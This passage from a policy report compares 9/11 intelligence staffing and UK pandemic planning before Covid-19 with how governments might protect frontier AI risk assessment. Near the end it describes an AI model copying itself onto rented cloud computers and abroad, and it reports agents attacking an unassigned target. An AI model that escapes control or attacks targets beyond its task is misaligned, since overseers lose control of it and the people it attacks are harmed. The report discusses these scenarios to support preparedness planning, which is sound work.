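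Tenet had limited power to enforce his declaration. Defense Department agencies accounted for about 80% of intelligence spending, and he did not control their money. But he could move some funds between agencies. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), as quoted by Courthouse News, found that he used this power six times in the five years before the attacks, and never for a programme against Bin Laden or al-Qaeda. According to Space Daily, the report also found that the Counterterrorist Center had not spent all its money and that officials had diverted some of it to other projects.

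Tenet called these conclusions "flat wrong". In *Statement of George J. Tenet*, Tenet (2007) pointed out that in August 2001 the same office had described the Center as well managed. In an earlier reply, quoted by The Washington Times (2015), he listed what else the agencies had to deal with, including wars in Bosnia and Kosovo, a possible war between India and Pakistan, and China's military build-up. His list is a fair account of the pressure on him, but it does not explain why none of the six transfers went towards fighting the enemy on whom he had declared war.

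### How many analysts

The inquiries give these figures for analysts. The Counterterrorist Center, or CTC, was the CIA's main office for work on terrorist groups.

| Analysts | Number |
|---|---|
| CTC, on al-Qaeda, September 1998 | 9 (full-time equivalent) |
| CTC and the CIA's analysis directorate, on al-Qaeda, 1999 | 17 |
| CTC's whole analytic group, on all terrorism | 30 to 40 |
| FBI, tactical analysis of al-Qaeda, before the attacks | Fewer than 10 |
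| FBI, strategic analysis of al-Qaeda, before the attacks | 1 |
| All agencies, moved to support NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, early 1999 | More than 800 |

The last row counts a temporary move of analysts across every agency, so it is not directly comparable with the others. But it shows that managers could find hundreds of analysts for a war a few months after Tenet's memorandum, when the CIA had 17 assigned to al-Qaeda.

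Most of CTC's analysts did not do strategic analysis either. McLaughlin conceded that they worked mainly on questions about collecting intelligence, such as helping officers in the field decide what to look for. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* describes a wider change at the CIA. During the Cold War, its analysts could spend years studying the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, as they dealt with more crises and round-the-clock television news, they increasingly wrote short reports on the latest events, and they especially valued getting an item into the president's daily briefing. Current intelligence had long crowded out long-range work, and in this case the agency's rewards also encouraged it.

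Tenet recognised the weakness in late 2000. CTC set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, and officials regarded the decision to give it about ten analysts as a major bureaucratic victory. CTC then had trouble finding the analysts, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

### Terrorism at the FBI

The FBI was responsible for countering terrorism inside the United States. In 1998 it made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority for the first time. Its counterterrorism budget had tripled in the mid-1990s but stayed roughly level from 1998 to 2001, and in 2000 it still had twice as many agents assigned to drug enforcement as to counterterrorism.

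About 1,300 FBI agents were working on counterterrorism on the day of the attacks. The 9/11 Commission staff paper *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States* gives this as 6% of the FBI's personnel. That percentage understates the effort because the total includes clerks and technicians. Among the FBI's roughly 11,000 agents, the share was closer to 12%. However, field offices often took these agents off terrorism to cover major criminal cases.

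The FBI's routines help explain why its new top priority led to so little change. Managers judged agents by arrests, indictments and convictions, and a long intelligence investigation might produce none of these. The heads of the 56 field offices largely set their own priorities, which reflected local crime. An internal review found that 66% of the FBI's analysts were not qualified for analytical work, and the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the country. Dale Watson, who ran the counterterrorism division, thought the FBI might have to hand much of its drug work to another agency to free enough people, but most FBI managers opposed this.

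Louis Freeh, the FBI director until June 2001, blamed a lack of money. He told the Joint Inquiry that he had asked for 1,895 more agents, analysts, linguists and other staff for counterterrorism over three years and received 76. Former budget officials replied that many agencies were facing cuts at the time. Janet Reno, the attorney general for most of Freeh's term, said that he had seemed unwilling to move people from other work, such as violent crime. These complaints can both be true, since Congress and the budget office gave him few new people and he did not reassign many of those he had.

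On 9 May 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress that his department had no higher priority than protecting citizens from terrorism. The next day the department issued guidance for its 2003 budget that stressed gun crime, drugs and civil rights and did not mention counterterrorism. Dale Watson, the head of the FBI's counterterrorism division, said he almost fell out of his chair when he saw it. Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, appealed for more counterterrorism money, but Ashcroft turned him down on 10 September, the day before the attacks.

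The date makes this episode look more important than it was. The extra money could not have stopped the attacks, because the 2003 fiscal year did not start until October 2002. For the 2002 budget, the administration had already proposed the largest percentage increase in the FBI's counterterrorism programme since 1997, though part of it was for security at the Winter Olympics. The dispute is more useful as evidence of how the department ranked its priorities four months after Ashcroft's testimony.

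### Zegart's explanation

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the CIA and FBI failed because they did not adapt to the end of the Cold War, even though their leaders knew that terrorism was a growing danger. She gives three reasons. People inside organisations resist change to protect familiar routines and careers. Presidents and members of Congress gain little from intelligence reform, which takes effort and wins few votes. Power in Washington is divided, which gives opponents many chances to block a reform.

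Her main evidence comes from 12 studies of intelligence and counterterrorism, published between the end of the Cold War and September 2001, which made 340 recommendations for improving the intelligence agencies. Zegart found that before the attacks the government had fully carried out 35 of them (about 10%) and taken no action on 268 (79%). Many of the studies identified the same problems, including poor coordination between agencies and weak procedures for setting priorities, so officials had heard about them repeatedly.

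The count is strong evidence that reform was difficult but weaker evidence about this attack. It gives a minor change in personnel rules the same weight as a major reorganisation, and some of the rejected proposals may have been bad. Zegart's second reason also overlaps with considered choice, because a president who knows that the agencies need reform but spends his time on something more popular has made a decision, even if the agencies' habits would have made reform hard anyway.

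### Money that arrived and facts that did not

According to the Joint Inquiry, spending on counterterrorism at least doubled at most intelligence agencies in the decade before the attacks, while funding for other missions fell or stayed level. Officials therefore did respond to the threat, but they were reluctant to go further because each increase now meant cutting something else, and other policymakers still wanted reports on Iraq, the Balkans and nuclear proliferation.

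The CIA and the White House disagreed about who should pay for the CIA's work against al-Qaeda. Clarke and his allies in the budget office repeatedly asked the CIA to find lower-priority programmes to cut. Clarke said the agency claimed there were none. Its leaders wanted to rebuild the whole agency after years of cuts, arguing that a stronger CIA would also be better at fighting terrorism. James Pavitt, who ran its spies, told the 9/11 Commission that his station chief in London was as much a part of the struggle as an officer in the Bin Laden unit. Meanwhile, the CIA paid for most of its work against al-Qaeda with supplemental appropriations, extra sums that Congress usually granted after an attack. The amounts varied, which made it hard to plan programmes that took years to develop.

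A second objection to blaming staff numbers is that the government already held important facts. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. In March it received a report that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not put either man on a watchlist or tell the FBI at the time, and both took part in the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought watchlisting them would probably not have stopped the plot by itself, because al-Qaeda replaced members who failed to enter the country and neither was one of the pilots.

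These errors were mainly organisational, since one agency had information that another needed. But staffing may have contributed. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit acknowledged that his overworked staff may have let up after weeks of long hours over the new year. When staff have no time to follow up reports, it can later look as if they didn't want to share them.

### Dahl and the missing details

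Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argues instead in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that broad warnings are common before surprise attacks and rarely make leaders act. In his view, prevention usually requires a specific warning about who will attack, where or when, and leaders who are willing to listen. The American navy, for example, had no warning this specific before Pearl Harbor, but in 1942 codebreakers told it that Japan's next target was Midway, and its commanders prepared an ambush.

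American officials' behaviour in the two years before September 2001 fits Dahl's argument well. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 people who were planning bombings, and a customs inspector caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport. Agencies that normally shared little sent information to airports and local police, and senior officials gave terrorism frequent attention. Tenet and Clarke raised the alarm again in the summer of 2001, but most of the intelligence was vague about the target and suggested an attack abroad. According to the 9/11 Commission, an FBI message in April had asked field offices for information without suggesting a threat at home. The government did not mobilise as it had in December 1999.

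The comparison is useful because many of the officials were the same, but the two cases differed in more than specificity. Ressam's arrest was on the front pages, and people were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium, so publicity may have influenced officials as much as the details did. A new president had also taken office by 2001.

Long-range studies can tell collectors which details to look for, even though Dahl's argument might suggest that governments should spend less on them and more on spies and intercepts. The Commission argues that if CTC's analysts had studied how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon, they would soon have seen that the plot needed someone who could fly a large jet. They could then have asked other agencies to report suspicious flight students. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona did report concerns about flight training,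 and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after his behaviour at a flight school in Minnesota. Tenet received a briefing on the arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings. Clarke recalled at least tens of thousands of threat reports, which illustrates Wohlstetter's point about noise.

### Staffing after the attacks

After the September 2001 attacks, the FBI gave counterterrorism more resources, a choice its managers had resisted. The number of counterterrorism agents rose from about 1,350 to nearly 2,400 by 2004, according to a later 9/11 Commission staff paper, and the bureau's national security funding nearly doubled. Some of the earlier obstacles were evidently less fixed than they had seemed, although leaders now had public support and money they had not had before.

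The New York Times reported in 2008 that the FBI had shifted more than 1,800 agents, nearly a third of those in its criminal programmes, to terrorism and intelligence. This left fewer people to investigate financial fraud as the mortgage crisis developed. The harm from neglecting fraud emerged over years, rather than in one morning as it had with terrorism. It is impossible to say how much fraud the reassigned agents would have caught, and some of the moves may still have been worthwhile.

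More staff did not necessarily mean more strategic analysis, either. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that CTC had grown from 300 employees to about 2,000, a tenth of the CIA's workforce. About a fifth of the agency's analysts had become "targeters", who searched for individuals to recruit, arrest or kill. A government can greatly expand its work on a threat after an attack and still have few people studying what the next attack might look like.

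### How far the case applies to AI

Anyone trying to raise the priority of frontier AI can learn from the period from 1998 to 2001, when Tenet and the FBI both gave terrorism the highest rank without deciding what their staff should stop doing, and most of the existing work continued. CTC struggled to fill ten posts, much as CAISI has struggled to recruit testers. CAISI's temporary loan, like the CIA's supplemental appropriations, is a poor basis for work that takes years.

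The FBI's incentives apply less well to AISI and CAISI, because these bodies do not lose credit for failing to make arrests and assessing AI risk is close to their main purpose. The comparison better fits an intelligence or police agency that treats AI as a small addition to its traditional work.

The threats also differ. By 1998 al-Qaeda had a known leader and a record of public threats and attacks. Agencies could recruit informants, intercept messages and arrest members. A terrorist group that used AI to make a weapon would give them similar opportunities, but an AI system that might one day escape its developer's control has no leader to follow and may not exist yet. The attack on Hugging Face provides little basis for predicting what more capable systems will do.

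Governments can ask AI developers for information and test their models before release, an advantage they lacked with al-Qaeda. A test showing that a particular model can break into hospital networks would be close to the tactical warning that Dahl describes. But someone has to design that test before the model is ready, when the only reason to do so may be the kind of general warning that leaders tend to ignore.

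## Pandemic planning before 2020

From 2008, the British government's National Risk Register ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious risk apart from deliberate attacks. Yet in 2018 and 2019, officials stopped much of their work on it to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

UK pandemic planning before 2020 is the most fully documented case of a single urgent task displacing other work, because the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 could compel officials to hand over documents and testify under oath. Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, published her first report in July 2024. Her witnesses knew how the pandemic had turned out, and many were defending their own decisions, so papers written before 2020 are better evidence than their testimony.

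### The lessons of exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Cygnus, a three-day exercise. They had to manage the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which could not expand quickly enough to take them.

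Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed the results with a committee of ministers in February 2017. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board of senior officials began work the next month and was supposed to finish by early 2018.

In June 2020, officials recorded their progress on the 22 lessons of Cygnus in a table that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published. They rated eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. These totals are only a rough guide because officials assessed their own progress. They counted two lessons about overwhelmed hospitals as complete after writing internal briefing papers, although the health service had not yet published guidance for its staff. However, they counted a lesson about antiviral drugs as unfinished partly because they continually review their plans for those drugs.

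### Operation Yellowhammer

Operation Yellowhammer was the government's planning for possible disruption from a no-deal Brexit, such as medicine shortages. In November 2018 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the Readiness Board that this work had grown a great deal and would continue. The board did not meet again for a year. In January 2019 her unit paused everything except no-deal planning and a few essential activities.

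The unit gave 56 of its 94 full-time-equivalent posts to preparing for a no-deal Brexit, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). Chris Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that the department had moved about 70 staff, according to Civil Service World's *DHSC perm sec admits 'ready for flu, ready for anything' shortcomings*. In *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the BBC journalist Jim Reed counts almost 20 pandemic projects that the department slowed, paused or stopped.

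| Work | Progress | What officials then did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for how organisations would work together in an influenza pandemic | Priority for the programme's next year | Paused it for Yellowhammer |
| Community health care in a pandemic | Draft strategy sent out for comment by February 2019 | Paused it and moved the staff to Brexit work |
| Adult social care in a pandemic | Policy paper finished | Paused work on guidance for the sector |
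| Public communications | Draft strategy agreed in May 2018 | Listed it as "not prioritised" in November 2019 |
| Update of the 2011 pandemic strategy | Waiting for the rest of the programme | Listed it as "not prioritised" in November 2019 |
| Northern Ireland's guidance on expanding health and social care | Under review in 2019 | Paused it and did not resume before Covid-19 |

Officials also paused or postponed work on scheduling an influenza exercise for 2019–20, according to the auditors' report, as quoted by The Herald.

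The pause lasted so long partly because the Brexit deadline kept moving. Britain was due to leave on 29 March 2019, but the date slipped to 12 April, then 31 October, and finally 31 January 2020. Each delay gave officials another reason to keep people on no-deal work. In November 2019, a year after the Readiness Board's last meeting, the health department still expected to put off updating its pandemic strategy for another six months.

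But the programme was already delayed before Yellowhammer. Hammond had complained in August 2017 that it lacked staff, and by April 2018 ministers had put back its completion by a year. Hallett (2024) concludes in *Module 1 report* that the programme would have missed its original deadline anyway. However, that deadline was in 2018 and the pandemic reached Britain in January 2020, so a programme that finished a year or more late could still have been useful. No-deal planning lengthened the delay, as a little extra urgent work does in the earlier example of a nearly full queue, but the inquiry did not estimate how much of the programme would have been ready without it.

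### How officials justified the pause

The Cabinet ordered that no-deal planning take priority. Emma Reed, who had run emergency preparedness at the health department since February 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she recalled sending ministers a paper on which work to continue and which to suspend. She had weighed a "real and present and credible threat" against "the risk of a threat". Social care was a particular worry because a no-deal exit could have left it short of workers, medicines and money.

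The inquiry's lawyer asked how this could justify pausing preparations for a pandemic that might kill about 800,000 people. His comparison makes the decision look worse than it was, since planning would have prevented only some of those deaths and Emma Reed expected a short pause. To use invented numbers, if such a pandemic had a 1% chance of starting in any year, and a year's delay in planning raised its death toll by 1%, the delay would add 80 expected deaths. A reasonable official might accept that risk to keep medicines reaching care homes. If the delay raised the toll by 10%, it would add 800 expected deaths, and the decision would be much harder to defend.

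Nobody seems to have done a calculation like this. The auditors found no evidence that the government had agreed how much pandemic risk it was willing to accept. Some of the people involved also lacked information that their departments had. ITV News' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023) reports a warning from 2016 that even a moderate pandemic would overrun the system. The health department's board had discussed the warning, but nobody told Emma Reed it had done so when she took over. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, said he had been reassured that a board was dealing with the lessons of Cygnus, but that board stopped meeting for a year four months after he took office.

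Ministers therefore deliberately put no-deal planning first, but there is less evidence that they knowingly accepted a greater danger from a pandemic.

### Whether Brexit planning helped

Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could then move to pandemic work. According to openDemocracy, Dowden disagreed that no-deal work had significantly damaged influenza planning, whereas Hammond had described "unprecedented resource pressure". Michael Gove, another Cabinet minister, agreed with Dowden, and Wormald said his department had gained general skills that it later used against Covid-19.

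Good evidence supports some of these benefits. Officials learned more about supply chains, built closer relationships with industry and increased stocks of critical medicines. In the June 2020 table, they also credited no-deal planning with speeding up reporting from local areas and making it easier to move staff in an emergency. An ethics group set up for pandemics did its first work under Yellowhammer, and the group's advice later informed decisions on fair access to treatment.

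Hallett acknowledged the benefits but gave more weight to the government's inability to prepare for one emergency without stopping work on another. Officials had moved people between priorities in at least 32 emergencies since 2009. Hallett did not try to calculate whether Yellowhammer did more good than harm, which would be very hard to do. The benefits were mostly general, such as experienced staff and better data, and could not replace a finished plan for care homes. They also depended on timing. Covid-19 arrived while the no-deal teams' experience was still recent, but if it had arrived five years later, many of those people would have moved on and the influenza plans might still have been unfinished.

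### The wrong virus

Hallett's other main finding was that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", which displacement by other urgent work does not explain. The health department's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, covered only influenza. It called for ministers to encourage healthy people to carry on as normal, and included no plans to close borders or stop mass gatherings. Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs and arranged to buy a vaccine once manufacturers developed one for the new flu strain. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, for which doctors at first had no drug or vaccine.

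Officials planned for one reasonable worst case per danger, which helped to hide this weakness. In the 2017 risk register, an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while a new infectious disease such as Ebola might kill up to 100. Nobody wrote a specific plan for a virus between these cases, one that killed a fairly small share of the people it infected but spread widely through people without symptoms. The Cabinet Office told the auditors that scientists had considered such a disease less likely. Emma Reed said that successive assessments had confirmed influenza as the pandemic to prepare for, but even if influenza was the most likely pandemic, officials still lacked guidance on how to respond to a different one.

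Finishing the Cygnus programme would mainly have given officials a better influenza plan. More staff could have clarified who did what under the 2011 strategy, but the government virtually abandoned that strategy when Covid-19 arrived. According to The Independent's *UK 'underprepared for severe pandemic because of planning for no-deal Brexit'* (2023), a Cabinet Office official accepted that pandemic planners had not considered lockdowns or long school closures.

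Ministers had asked some of the right questions. At their meeting in February 2017, they wanted planners to describe pandemics with different characteristics, consider keeping non-essential workers at home, and look at more radical ways of controlling infection. Officials left all three subjects out of the Readiness Board's work plan that April, more than a year and a half before the board stopped meeting, so Yellowhammer cannot have caused the omission.

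The government had also rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, a simulation of 50 cases of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in England. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's response and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department assigned none of the actions to anyone, and officials never completed the briefing or the comparison. South Korea, meanwhile, had built a network of laboratories that could expand testing rapidly, which it used in early 2020.

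Staff shortages contributed to the failure of analysis. The health department paused a study of East Asian quarantine methods to reduce its workload, apparently by autumn 2016, and never resumed it. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, told the inquiry that ministers and officials had filled the group's agendas with tasks, leaving members no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. Extra time could therefore have helped, but only if officials had left some of it free for questions that nobody in government was asking. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, suggested that advisers should spend about a fifth of their time on such questions.

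Some of the influenza planning was still useful. Officials based the Coronavirus Act 2020 on a draft influenza law written after Cygnus, and hospitals used protective equipment from the influenza stockpile. Plans for social care would have helped against any virus that filled the hospitals, so pausing that work probably did more harm than pausing the work on communications or strategy.

### The American health directorate

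The United States had a similar argument about whether a 2018 decision had weakened its response. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, President Obama's National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018 President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, closed it as a separate office.

Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, wrote in The Washington Post in March 2020 that its closure had contributed to a sluggish response to Covid-19. She thought the office would have pushed agencies to act early and spotted their failures sooner. Tim Morrison, who had led the office that took over the directorate's duties, replied in the same newspaper three days later. He said Bolton had merged three overlapping directorates (arms control, terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction, and health) to shrink a bloated staff. Morrison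 thought the merged office was stronger because experts on related subjects worked together.

The two accounts agree that the separate office closed, its duties moved elsewhere and some work continued. They disagree about whether health lost influence when one director became responsible for both health and nuclear weapons. Staff numbers before and after the merger would help settle this, but would not show how often the new director raised pandemics with Bolton.

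The merger probably did not stop the warning about Covid-19 from reaching the president. Bob Woodward reports in *Rage* (2020) that Trump's next national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, told him in late January 2020 that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. A stronger health office might still have helped with practical matters, such as getting working tests to laboratories sooner. The merger is weak evidence of displacement, since no urgent task took the staff away. It looks more like the later closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which was also a deliberate reorganisation.

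Three months before that warning, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second of 195 countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States scored 83.5 out of 100 and Britain 77.9, while the average was 40.2. Both countries later had more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries with lower scores, including New Zealand.

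The researchers had warned that no country was fully prepared. Death rates also depend on age, health and political decisions that no index could predict. But the researchers worked from public information, such as laws, plans and laboratory systems, so they could not easily see that a British board had stopped meeting. The 2026 comparison of AI safety in 24 countries has the same weakness.

### Money and posts after Covid-19

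Britain built a huge testing system during the pandemic and then closed much of it. One large laboratory in Leamington Spa opened in 2021 and closed in January 2023. Hallett later recommended that the government keep the basic parts of the system so that it could expand them again.

The UK government says it has changed its crisis structures in response to her first report. In June 2025 it announced £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, in July it published a Resilience Action Plan, and in the autumn it held a national pandemic exercise. These are real commitments, but the centres and the exercise do not show how many people normally work on pandemic planning, or whether their managers could move them to the next emergency.

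The American government made larger cuts. In March 2025 the health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health bodies, arguing that the pandemic was over. Some of the money was paying for laboratories and disease monitoring that would be useful in another outbreak. A court blocked the cuts in the states that sued. In August the department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, doubted that the vaccines worked well against respiratory infections. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the White House also proposed ending a programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies.

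Posts were also insecure. Congress had created a permanent White House pandemic office by law in 2022, but Gerald Parker, who led the White House's work on biosecurity and pandemics under Trump, resigned in July 2025 after about six months. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters give little credit for preparedness may help explain why leaders felt able to cut preparedness work, but Kennedy based his decision on vaccines on his view of the science.

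### The test for AI

Pandemic influenza had been at the top of Britain's national risk register for a decade when the government moved pandemic planners to work on a no-deal Brexit. Frontier AI has no comparable entry, because Britain treats it mainly as a chronic risk. Even if ministers ranked it higher, that would be weak evidence that its analysts would stay on AI risk when a task with a fixed deadline arrived. A record of which staff moved, what work they stopped and when they returned would be better evidence.

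AI policy itself could also create the deadline. If the White House task force borrowed five of CAISI's testers to help write its February report, work on new tests could stop even though the government is paying more attention to AI than ever. As with Yellowhammer, the borrowed staff might learn something useful, but the new tests would still be late.

Analysts whose time is protected could still study the wrong danger. Pandemic planners focused too narrowly on influenza before 2020, and governments could do the same with AI hacking tests, because testers know how to run them and officials can understand the scores. With more testers, AISI could have measured Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill more precisely in April 2026, but these tests would not have shown whether agents would attack a target nobody had given them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

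## Proposals for protecting long-range AI work

Britain's pandemic planners lost staff to no-deal Brexit work even though influenza topped the national risk register. A government that wants to keep staff on frontier AI risk assessment through its next crisis therefore needs to do more than rank the risk highly. It could write the work into law, keep outside experts in reserve, plan for many crises at once, put analysts in a separate unit, or make companies report what they know. Each proposal assumes a particular reason why the work gets neglected.

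### A duty in law: the European AI Office

A legal duty to assess AI risks makes most sense if governments neglect this work because no agency is responsible for it, or because managers can drop it without consequences. The European Union is the best place to test this, because its AI Act assigns responsibility.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in January 2024, according to the OECD, and the AI Act came into force that August. The Commission and national governments share enforcement, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), but the Office supervises general-purpose models directly. It has to check that developers of the most capable ones are dealing with "systemic risks" such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Office has well over 100 responsibilities in total, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are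 plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

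The Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, which copyright holders want to see. The Act requires the Office to do both kinds of work, so it does not stop managers from moving staff from work on loss of control to work on copyright.

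The Office has grown, but more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. But in July 2026 it had 145, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

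Only about half of the 145 staff worked in the two main enforcement units, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts differ by a few people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the safety unit had more than 40 staff in June, most with technical backgrounds.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Negotiators provisionally agreed that budget on 11 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). It is unclear from the total of €199.7 billion whether the posts are included. The request may already have shrunk, since *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff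 to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53.

The two enforcement units would have about 110 people even if all 38 recruits joined them. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units. A 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus also made the Office responsible for supervising AI products that companies build on their own models, as well as AI built into very large online platforms.

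Transformer blames the slow growth mainly on hiring rules. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, which were taxed lightly but were far below what AI companies pay. Recruits must be EU citizens, there is pressure to balance nationalities, and some applicants took other jobs during the months of waiting. In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no permanent head.

The legal duty has probably helped to keep the AI Office in existence, and there is no public sign that managers moved its safety staff to other emergencies. But the Office still had unfilled posts, and money and freedom to hire seem to have mattered more for staffing than a statute. Britain's AISI had no equivalent law, yet it employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It had started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and could hire people of nearly any nationality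 for many technical jobs.

### Experts in reserve

If hiring rules are the obstacle, a government could arrange to borrow experts in emergencies instead of employing them year-round. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), examines this idea. It draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, analyses American hiring rules, and describes seven possible crises, two in depth.

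Most of the relevant expertise is outside government. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, and others work at universities, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and federally funded research centres. CAISI and the national laboratories have specialists too, but their teams are small and overextended.

The US government cannot borrow outside AI experts quickly, because even its faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. One route lets an agency share the cost of an expert's salary with the expert's employer, but it excludes for-profit companies. Another is open to company staff, but they are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year. Many AI experts in America cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens,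 and past drug use can disqualify others.

Conflicts of interest are harder to solve, because few AI engineers would sell their company shares to do a few weeks of government work. Restrictions on what they could do afterwards might last much longer than the job. The government has good reasons for these rules, because an engineer with shares in one company could profit from an investigation of its rival.

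LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with job protection like that of military reservists. This could cost much less than employing them full-time. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, 200 full-time specialists at $350,000 a year each would cost $70 million, while 200 reservists training for 15 days a year at the same daily rate would cost about $5 million, plus clearances and administration.

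Interviews are good for identifying obstructive rules, but they cannot show how many reservists would report for duty, since employers might need them most in the same crisis. In July 2026, for example, the people who best understood OpenAI's agents worked for OpenAI, which could hardly supply neutral investigators of its own incident.

LawAI designed the corps for emergencies, so it would not write long-range studies. The corps could still protect those studies indirectly if managers called up reservists instead of taking CAISI's testers off their usual work. Managers would need some discipline to do this, since they may prefer to use a nearby colleague when they are in a hurry.

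### Planning for many futures

Governments may also neglect AI because officials cannot agree on which dangers are likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that officials should stop waiting for an answer. It argues that governments can work out what they must be able to do in a crisis, even though accurately assessing and comparing the risks is impractical. It proposes imagining a wide range of crises and building the capabilities that help in many of them. American defence and homeland security planners already use versions of this method.

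One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If its developer notices at midnight and calls the government, someone has to answer and an agency has to take charge. The agency's staff need a contact at the cloud company and the legal power to have the computers switched off. If the model has also copied itself to a data centre abroad, they need help from that country's government. Officials can find out today which of these they lack without knowing whether such an escape is likely in one year or in 20.

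Mengesha and colleagues chose four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type, they varied three features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations. For each capability, they then asked whether it would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and the harm it might do to others.

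The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so its numbers are tentative. Getting institutions to act and working with other governments came near the top under most of the rules tested for choosing between capabilities. But getting institutions to act was rated as able to decide the outcome in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off a deployed model. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with half of them might still fail.

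The method relies on judgements about risk more than it first appears to. Planners might start with four scenarios: the escaped model, a stolen model running on rented computers, AI agents attacking hospitals from the cloud, and a germ designed with AI. They might then add three more biological scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios each capability would help with.

| Capability | Original four scenarios | All seven scenarios |
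|---|---|---|
| A lead agency with someone on duty at night | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 |
| Power to switch off rented computers | 3 of 4 | 3 of 7 |
| A laboratory that can identify unknown germs | 1 of 4 | 4 of 7 |

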